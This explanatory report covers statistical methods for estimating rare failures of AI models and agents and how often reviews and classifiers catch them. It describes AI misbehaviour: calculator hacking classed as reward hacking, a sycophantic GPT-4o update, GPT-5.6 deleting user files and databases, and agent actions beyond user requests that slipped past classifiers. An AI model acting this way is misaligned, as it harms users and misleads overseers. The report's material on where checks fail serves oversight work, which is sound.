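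Suppose a team has logged 200 failures in 100,000 tasks and sorted them by mode, and 30 modes appear only once. The next failure has about a 15% chance (30/200) of belonging to a new mode. The chance that any given task reveals a new mode is about 30 in 100,000, so at 1,000 tasks a day the team should expect a new mode every three or four days.

The 15% estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) guarantees that the error with *N* events is at most 1/*N* + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/*N*), with probability at least 1 − γ. With 200 failures and 95% confidence, the estimate could be off by as much as 36 percentage points. The error is usually smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for any mixture of modes, but a team with a few dozen failures should not take the figure literally.

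Fixing failures also inflates the estimate, because a failure mode that the team fixes after one occurrence can't appear again and so looks rarer than it was. The team can avoid this by recording each time the triggering condition recurs, even if the agent now handles it. If no failures have been observed, the estimate is zero, and the rule of three is a better guide. By that rule, 90,000 clean runs are still compatible with about 33 failures in the next million tasks.

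*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the same reasoning to situations instead of failures. It sets a threshold so that it counts situations the system has encountered too few times as well as those it has never encountered. A team could use this before anything goes wrong. If 8% of its tasks are of kinds the agent has done fewer than 30 times, the team has little evidence about that 8%, however long the overall record is.

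### Forecasting from near misses

Counting has a limit, because a test that produces no failures gives no hint of how close the agent came to one. Replayed traffic has the same problem with behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get around it by measuring near misses. A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so a query that got a safe answer may have had a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Their method works as follows:

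1. Collect a sample of queries, say 1,000, like those the model will receive after release.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, *p*ₑ, either by sampling many answers and counting the harmful ones or by calculating the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*ₑ), which rises with *p*ₑ.
4. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, estimate *S*(ψ), the share of all queries that would score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that log *S*(ψ) is often close to a straight line at the top end, so fit log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b* to the ten points.
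5. For a deployment of *n* queries, extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, which is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert it back to a probability.

On this line, −log *p*ₑ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the tenth-highest elicitation probability among 1,000 queries is 10⁻⁶, the highest is 10⁻⁴, and the others between them fall on the line. From the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000, the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, or by a third. It should then shrink to about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000. So although every answer in the test was probably harmless, the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will get a harmful answer about one time in 60.

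Small probabilities also add up across queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk too, and the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues mainly tested whether models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. Newer models have long since replaced all four.

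The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than 3.5 on average, a factor of over 3,000. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. A smaller, more realistic test counted harmful answers among many samples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

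Jones and colleagues point out that a fit to ten scores depends heavily on which queries are in the sample. They also assume that later queries will be of the same kind as those tested. This held in their experiments because another model wrote all the queries for a given substance from one instruction.

Real users are more varied, and the method did worse on their prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used toxic prompts that people had sent to chatbots and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they picked to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues had typically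 extrapolated much further in their own forecasts.

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into three parts. First, chance affects which scores reach the top ten, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high. Second, the top end of the scores may curve away from a straight line in either direction. Third, the sample may lack a rare kind of input that the deployment will contain, and this omission always makes the forecast too low. In one of their simulations, 0.15% of tasks were of a dangerous kind. A sample of 96 tasks usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 1,920 contained about three.

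Better statistics can't fix that last error if performance on common tasks is a poor guide to performance on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model until a small sample predicts its worst results. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training for accuracy alone can raise the risk, though. When they left out a safeguard against this, the forecasts improved but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. They tested the method on models of up to eight billion parameters, and a customer who rents a model can't use it.

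### Measuring rare outputs directly

Measuring elicitation probabilities takes a lot of computation, so Jones and colleagues mostly relied on the probability of one fixed harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the chance of any harmful answer with less computation. It also shows that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes comply with. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely answer. Over 10,000 sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

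An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and even a good judge makes mistakes over so many samples. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would, on average, flag at least one answer for 63% of requests whose answers were all safe. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can affect their estimates.

They also use importance sampling, which takes less compute. They alter the model so that it fails more often, collect its failures, and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model produces a certain bad answer once in 50 attempts and the original would produce it once in 10,000, each occurrence counts as 0.005 of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

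These estimates also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to get around safeguards. For Qwen2.5-7B, the most harmful rewording of one request raised the chance of a harmful answer from 1 in 5,000 to 45%. A team that tests only one phrasing of a task therefore learns little about how the agent will handle the same task when a colleague words it differently.

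Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests were good predictors of the highest risk among the other 70%. But the split was random, so most requests had rewordings in both groups, and the test could not show whether the method works on a new kind of request.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events, down to one in a billion. They trained the altered model towards the event using a signal that rises as an output gets closer to it, so they didn't need to have seen the event first. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they needed only 128 samples per estimate after training. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The method estimates how often chance variation in the response to a fixed input produces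 the event, so it can't find a rare input that nobody thought to test.

It has also not been shown to work on agents, although Yang and colleagues designed it with agents in mind. They explain that agents are difficult because whether an agent deleted important data, for example, has a yes-or-no answer, which gives a search no guidance until the deletion happens. A useful signal would have to measure partial progress towards the failure.

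A team can record some partial progress toward a failure without access to the model. For data deletion, it could log each time the agent opens production credentials without needing them, runs a command in the wrong environment, or attempts a deletion that its permissions block. These events should be far more common than a successful deletion, so the team could see a rise in them within weeks. The log would give the team no warning of a deletion that involved none of these steps.

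## Establishing that a failure mode exists

Sooner or later an agent will appear to make a mistake, such as putting the wrong date on an invoice. This may be a one-off error or a sign of a failure mode that will produce more wrong dates. The request may also have been vague, or a grader may have marked a correct invoice as wrong.

### Six kinds of evidence

A team can call a failure mode fully established once it has saved a record of the failure, reproduced it, determined which conditions do and don't trigger it, estimated its rate with an uncertainty interval, and identified its cause and severity. The table uses the example of an invented agent that gets dates wrong when a task spans two time zones.

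| Evidence | What the team has | What it can already do |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved record | The request, the agent's steps, the invoice and the software versions | Correct the invoice, search old ones for the same error, tell the supplier |
| Reproduction | The same error in 2 of 20 reruns | Warn colleagues, add a test |
| Bounded trigger | Errors when a task spans two time zones, none otherwise | Give those tasks to a person, or check every one |
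| Rate with interval | 30 errors in 1,000 such tasks, so a rate between 2.0% and 4.3% with 95% confidence | Work out the expected loss and how much checking it justifies |
| Cause | A calendar tool that leaves out the time zone | Repair the tool, look at other tasks that use it |
| Severity | About $200 per wrong invoice | Decide how urgent the rest is |

The evidence needn't arrive in this order. The severity is often obvious from the first case, and the cause may never turn up.

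Waiting for all six can cost more than acting early. Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that its agent has a failure mode that would occur about once a week and cost $5,000 each time. Each week of waiting then costs $1,500 on average. If having a person do the affected tasks costs $400 a week, the team should hand those tasks to a person now and investigate afterwards. Doing so would break even if the chance were 8%.

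In July 2026, users could protect themselves from a failure mode before anyone had published how often it occurred. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, according to press coverage collected by the AI Incident Database. By 12 July, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) had recorded the damage. By 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI had described the usual circumstances in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). The agent had full access to the computer, with no sandbox (a barrier limiting what it can access) and no automatic review. It tried to use the setting for the user's home directory to define a temporary folder, and deleted the real one by mistake.

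Sottiaux mentioned "a handful of reports" and gave no rate. Users didn't need a rate to decide to switch the sandbox back on, because losing a home directory is severe and doing so has little downside. A mix-up over the home directory may not explain every case, though, since Techzine reported that developers had also seen the model delete entire production databases.

### Records, reruns and triggers

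A team should save the record of a suspected failure immediately, because an agent's output varies between attempts and the supplier may change the system overnight. The supplier may not have a usable copy, so the example a user kept may be the only evidence anyone can examine. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an account of faults in its Claude models in August and September 2025, explains that privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't reported.

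Being unable to reproduce a failure proves little unless the team tries many times. If the failure occurs in 5% of attempts, a team that does 20 reruns has a 36% chance of missing it. The team needs 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Even then, the reruns may differ from the original in ways that matter. One of Anthropic's faults was in a compiler, the program that translates a model's code for the chips it runs on. The fault sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's options. This depended on which operations ran just before and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. That was sensible, since it knew how the fault could arise and had little to lose.

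To narrow down what triggers a failure, a team looks for conditions that are common among the failures and rare elsewhere. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so mentions per reply were about 78 times as common with that personality as without it. This led OpenAI to the cause, a training reward for sounding nerdy that had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

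Switching off the Nerdy personality would not have removed the failure mode. During training, mentions of the creatures rose at nearly the same relative pace in answers without the personality as in answers with it. GPT-5.5 never had the personality and still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI measured a 175% rise in use of the word "goblin" after GPT-5.1's launch in November 2025, but the level didn't look alarming, and the company found the cause only months later. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent to suppress the habit. The delay hardly mattered for goblins, but a similar delay with a dangerous habit would also have let that habit into the next model.

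Once a team knows what triggers a failure, it should measure the failure rate per occurrence of that trigger, just as Waymo's school bus violations should be counted per stopped bus and not per mile.

### How many runs it takes to see a change

Often the team already knows about a failure mode and wants to learn whether an update has made it more common. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the failure rates before and after the update, and suppose the team observes *n* runs of each version. The difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of

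√([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*)

By the usual 5% standard, the team counts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold (80% power), the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting *p*₂ − *p*₁ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

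For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, this is 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 runs per version.

| Rate before | Rate after | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.6 million |

A team with 10,000 tasks a month would need more than two months of records on each side of the update to notice that its failure rate had doubled. With 3,000 runs of each version, it would expect three failures before the update and six after, a difference that often arises by chance. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, so the team would need more records if failures cluster.

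Detecting a change in the failure rate takes far fewer runs when the trigger is known. Suppose all the failures occur in the 2% of tasks that span two time zones. If the overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the rate on those tasks rises from 5% to 10%, and about 430 runs of them per version are enough to detect the increase.

The team should also run both versions on the same tasks in the same period. When Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT week by week, rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI had also changed the model's instructions in that time, which may explain part of the variation. A team that compares last month with this month can easily blame the model for a change that had another cause.

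Sample size also limits how far a search can rule out failure modes that nobody has seen. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour with at least ten cases in about 700,000 conversations. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could be 95% sure of finding every one that occurred at least 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. They found none. Rarer kinds could still exist, as could kinds the audit can't recognise. The evidence that it can recognise new misbehaviour comes from one fairly common example.

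### When the grader errs more often than the agent

Most teams can't read 23,500 runs, so they have another model grade them. Suppose an agent fails once in 10,000 runs, and the grader flags 99% of failures but also 1% of good runs. In a million runs, it would flag 99 of the 100 failures and 9,999 of the 999,900 good runs. Only about 1 in 100 of its 10,098 flags would be correct. A team that counted every flag as a failure would report a failure rate of about 1%, which is about 100 times the true rate.

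The team can correct for this if it knows how often the grader errs. Let *f* be the share of all runs that the grader flags, *s* the share of failures that it flags, and *w* the share of good runs that it wrongly flags. The flags come from failures and good runs together, so *f* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*w*, and therefore

*p* = (*f* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*)

With the numbers above, *p* = (0.010098 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

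A small error in the estimate of *w* causes a large error in the estimated failure rate. If *w* were 0.9% instead of 1%, the same flags would imply a failure rate of 0.11%, eleven times as high. If it were 1.1%, the formula would give a negative rate. To know *w* to within half the failure rate, people would have to check about 15 million good runs by hand.

Reading only a sample of the flags takes much less work. If a person reads a random 1,000 of the 10,098 flags and confirms ten as real failures, about 1% of the flags are real, and the failure rate is roughly 1.01% × 1% / 0.99, again about 1 in 10,000. With only ten confirmed cases, the true rate could be half that or nearly double. This calculation doesn't use *w*, but it still uses *s*, which the team can measure only on known failures. Adding a second grader can reduce the number of flags a person has to read. If it had the same error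 rates but made its mistakes independently, half of the runs that both graders flagged would be real failures. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

Comparisons between versions are more robust to the grader's false flags than estimates of a single version's failure rate, because *w*, the fraction of successful runs wrongly flagged, cancels when one flagged fraction is subtracted from the other. If the grader has the same error rates on both versions, the change in the failure rate is (*f*₂ − *f*₁) / (*s* − *w*), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the fractions of runs flagged in each version and *s* is the fraction of failures the grader catches. False flags still add noise, so telling a 0.1% failure rate from 0.2% takes about 185,000 runs per version with this grader, compared with 23,500 with an error-free one.

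Real graders can wrongly flag far fewer replies than the one in this example. Williams and colleagues' graders flagged some behaviours in fewer than ten replies per 100,000, so the wrong flags for those behaviours must also number fewer than ten per 100,000. But a low flag rate doesn't show that the few flags are right.

Graders also make mistakes that an error rate doesn't describe well. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports that staff read the failures on one image test about self-harm and found that some had been flagged wrongly. In a coding test for deception, the model sometimes received a task that didn't match the codebase and tried to write the whole missing codebase itself. This counted against the model, though OpenAI thought it arguably benign.

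OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports an apparent decline in how well a monitor could read the model's reasoning. The decline seemed to come largely from a disagreement over definitions, because the monitor looked for anything suspicious while the grader counted only one kind of misconduct. OpenAI decided to drop that test and another from later reports until it had fixed them. Before estimating *s* and *w*, a team therefore has to write down what counts as a failure and have two people apply the definition to the same 50 outputs.

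### How companies found their own faults

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while appearing to search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing the work as intended. No test tracked the behaviour when GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, but OpenAI had identified it by the end of the year. Williams and colleagues later found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release.

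Sheahan and Carroll also replayed public chats that were more than a year older than GPT-5.1. The model showed the behaviour at a similar rate, so users' earlier conversations with it can't have been the cause.

The failure mode persisted after it was established. It occurred in 11 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2. OpenAI was checking for the behaviour by the time it released GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 per 100,000, but it rose to 35.

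An April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The first sign came before release, when some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The results of OpenAI's prepared tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. People also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users.

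The A/B test measured whether users were pleased, and a sycophantic model is good at pleasing them, so a larger test would not have helped. OpenAI released the update and, after a weekend of watching users' reactions, concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback the next day. Afterwards, it tentatively attributed the problem to several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which together had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had acted on the problem's severity and a clear pattern, without publishing how often it occurred or confirming its cause.

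Anthropic's three faults of 2025 were harder to see because they overlapped. One sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations, another put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third was the compiler fault. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones until late that month. Its evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

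The routing fault was probably harder to detect because it at first affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If requests normally go wrong 5% of the time and misrouted ones 55% of the time (both invented figures), the overall rate would rise only from 5% to 5.4%, and a test would need about 48,000 runs per version to detect the change. But a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up messages sent there too, and would see repeated failures in one session while the average hardly changed. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the misrouting much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. Complaints jumped, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified the causes of all three faults by 12 September.

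Something similar happened in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in its coding products, none of them to the model itself:

- It lowered the default amount of reasoning, to stop long delays.
- A change meant to clear old reasoning once, after an hour's break, instead cleared it at every later turn, so the agent forgot why it was doing things.
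- A new instruction limited the agent to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final answers.

Users again noticed the problems first, and neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' own use initially reproduced them. The fault that cleared old reasoning had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments kept staff from seeing it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The word limit had also passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the problem by removing lines from the instructions one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Reliably detecting a fall from 70% to 67% would take nearly 3,800 runs per version, so a smaller test could easily have missed it.

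The companies' own dates show how long each fault lasted before the first fix or rollback.

| Fault | Introduced | First fix or rollback | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 3 |
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
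| Repeatedly cleared reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Word limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The two cases that took longest to find were those in which answers got somewhat worse. Stray characters are easier to identify because a working model almost never puts Thai in the middle of an English answer, so one saved example is strong evidence of a fault. Sycophancy was found quickly, partly because the update reached everyone within two days. The word limit's symptoms were also vague, but Anthropic was already investigating when it introduced the limit.

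### How much users' complaints prove

In both of Anthropic's episodes, users complained before the metrics showed a problem, and Anthropic credits their reports with helping it find the faults. Users encounter far more situations than any test covers, and they notice when a tool they use daily gets worse. Their complaints can also contradict their behaviour. Most people kept the lower reasoning setting even after Anthropic made it easier to change, so anyone looking only at usage figures would have thought they were content.

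Still, a rise in complaints is weak evidence about the model. The number of complaints depends on how many tasks users do, how often the agent fails, and how likely users are to report a failure. If use grows by half and press coverage doubles the chance that someone reports a failure, complaints triple with no change in how often the agent fails. There was such coverage in April 2026, when *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints nine days before Anthropic explained them. Complaints also mix up different problems. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, people describe freezes, a possible outage and worse answers as if they were one decline.

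OpenAI investigated complaints of this kind about Codex in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the company had all its employees use the same set-up as customers, linked each report to the hardware involved, and assigned a team to test one hypothesis after another for a week. The team found several small faults but no single large one. The small faults included slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the agent switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

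Changes in how people used Codex probably explained some of the complaints. More people were using it, more often and with more tools attached. More sessions also ran long enough for the agent to replace the conversation with a summary and continue from there. Tests confirmed that its work got worse each time it did this. Users could have been right that their results had declined even if the model was as good as before.

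According to johnzfitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the investigation also missed a security change in how the program starts, which had gone unnoticed since a release on 1 October. On 8 January 2026, more than two months after OpenAI published its findings, johnzfitch filed a report with a cause, a way to reproduce the problem and measurements. A fix followed the next day.

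## Estimating whether a failure will be caught

Teams often accept a known failure mode because they expect review to catch it. That expectation is an estimate of the catch rate, *c*, and needs its own evidence. For example, the fault that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning in the spring of 2026 passed both human and automated review.

A review log can't show how likely a reviewer is to catch a failure, and frequent blocking is only weak evidence that it will. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested automated approvers, programs that decide whether a coding agent may run a command. One of them blocked at least one command in 87% of tasks, but it blocked the command that did the damage in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks. It also wrongly blocked commands in 8.8% of the matched harmless versions of those tasks, so it was no better than chance at telling the two apart.

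To measure *c*, a team has to use failures it already knows about. A seeded failure is a known failure that someone places among real work to test the checks. If reviewers stop 40 of 50 seeded failures, *c* for failures of that kind is about 80%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 89%. By the rule of three, reviewers who stop all 100 seeded failures could still be missing 3% of such failures. To show that it catches 97% of faulty database migrations, a team would therefore have to seed about 100 of them and miss none.

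### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of this kind on an AI agent's actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study, and they worked in a specially built environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text was different. Anthropic also ran its automated classifier on the same commands.

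| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The share people stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of testers, not a measured change in the same people as they tired. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If the late commands went mostly to people who clicked through prompts quickly, that would account for some of the fall.

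The artificial setting could have pushed the 13.6% in either direction. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it sells the product and used the experiment to justify making the classifier the default. Even so, only a very large bias could reverse a result of 800 to 6.

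Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in employees' real work, so this version probably didn't reach 89% by blocking nearly everything.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison can't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many dangerous actions the agents attempted. Users also chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

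A check can't catch a failure that never reaches it. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules that allowed nearly every one. If half of a team's failures skip the prompt and people stop 13.6% of the rest, *c* is only 6.8%.

### How the catch rate depends on the test

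The classifier's own miss rate varied about threefold with the failures in the test.

| Test | Share the classifier missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 commands in the tester experiment | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |

Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, so the seeds don't explain all of the variation. The 52 real actions are closest to what a team would face, but the sample is so small that the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

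In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of shared code. A planted failure that no user could plausibly have requested doesn't test this weakness. Anthropic says the classifier is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high.

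A test also has to include enough failures that reach the check. In an outside evaluation with the classifier on, all 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models failed. With the safeguards off, Anthropic reports an average success rate of 0.09%, which would be about two attempts in 2,160. The models resisted nearly all of the attacks by themselves, so the result provides almost no evidence about the classifier's catch rate.

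### When checks miss the same failures

Adding human review to the classifier raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, although many teams expect each check to catch what the other misses. People stopped 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, leaving 110 escapes. If people and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, people would have stopped 13.6% of those commands, or about 16.

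People did better on the commands that the classifier also blocked, stopping 14.6% of them. The most likely explanation is that some commands looked harmless, so both people and the classifier missed them. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce, though the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands.

To find what a second check adds, a team has to measure it on the failures that the first one missed:

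joint catch rate = *c*₁ + (1 − *c*₁) × (the second check's catch rate on what the first missed)

Even this may be optimistic, since a person who knows that a classifier has approved a command may look at it less carefully.

Adding a second check can also lower the catch rate if it can overrule the first. Anthropic's classifier has a fast filter that flags suspicious actions and a slower stage that reviews only those, so it blocks an action only when both stages flag it. On the 52 real actions, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. But adding the second stage reduced wrong blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%.

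Using several AI reviewers has the same problem with shared mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same 1,000 items. When *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

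Switching to a different kind of judge may not catch many more failures. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the language models it tested repeated nearly all of one specialised decision model's confident errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself, especially if the judge and the model being judged come from the same company. If another copy of the same model reviews an agent's work, the team should therefore expect it to accept many of the agent's misunderstandings.

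People and software can miss different kinds of failure, which makes one useful for checking the other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, at least one human first reader missed 15 of 95 cancers, and four of those 15 appeared as an asymmetry or a denser patch. The AI missed eight cancers, none of that type. These numbers are small, but they illustrate why a team should look for a second check that tends to miss different failures from the first.

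### Correcting a clean record

The rule of three's bound of 3/*n* holds only if the team notices every failure. If it notices only a share *c*, each task has a probability of *pc* of producing a failure that anyone sees. The chance of *n* clean runs is then (1 − *pc*)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*n* × *c*)

The table applies this to 3,000 clean runs.

| Catch rate (*c*) | Upper bound on *p* | Escaped failures the 3,000 runs could contain |
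|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 0 |
| 89% | 0.11% | Fewer than 1 |
| 50% | 0.20% | 3 |
| 13.6% | 0.74% | 19 |
| 5% | 2.0% | 57 |

With reviewers like Anthropic's testers, 3,000 clean runs support a failure rate below 0.74%, not 0.1%. Supporting 0.1% would take about 22,000 clean runs.

Failures discovered later also count as noticed here, even if they have already done harm. A team can therefore tighten the bound by waiting for complaints before it declares old runs clean. It should also use the low end of its interval for *c*, because overestimating the catch rate makes the agent look better than it is.

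### Estimating misses from two reviewers

A team without seeded failures can roughly estimate how many failures it misses by having two people review the same work separately. Suppose the first finds 20 real failures, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 20, which suggests she finds about half of all failures. If her 15 are half of the total, there are 30. Together the reviewers found 25, so they probably missed 5.

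The general formula is

total = (first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds) / shared finds

Biologists devised this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many they caught again. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated its use in software inspection, where reviewers find 57% of defects on average. Of six versions, they recommend one by Chapman that corrects for small numbers. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives 29.5 failures in this example. Using this estimate to decide whether to inspect a document again worked better than the usual practice of never inspecting again.

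The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. Suppose the work contains another 20 failures that neither reviewer can recognise. Their lists and the estimate of 30 stay the same, but the true total is 50. The estimate is also too low when some failures are just harder for both reviewers to find, because both find the obvious ones and their lists overlap more than they would by chance.

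The true number of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment is known, so the experiment shows how large the error can be. Treating people and the classifier as the two reviewers gives an estimated total of 143 × 937 / 137, or 978. Together they stopped 943, which implies about 35 misses, but they actually missed 110.

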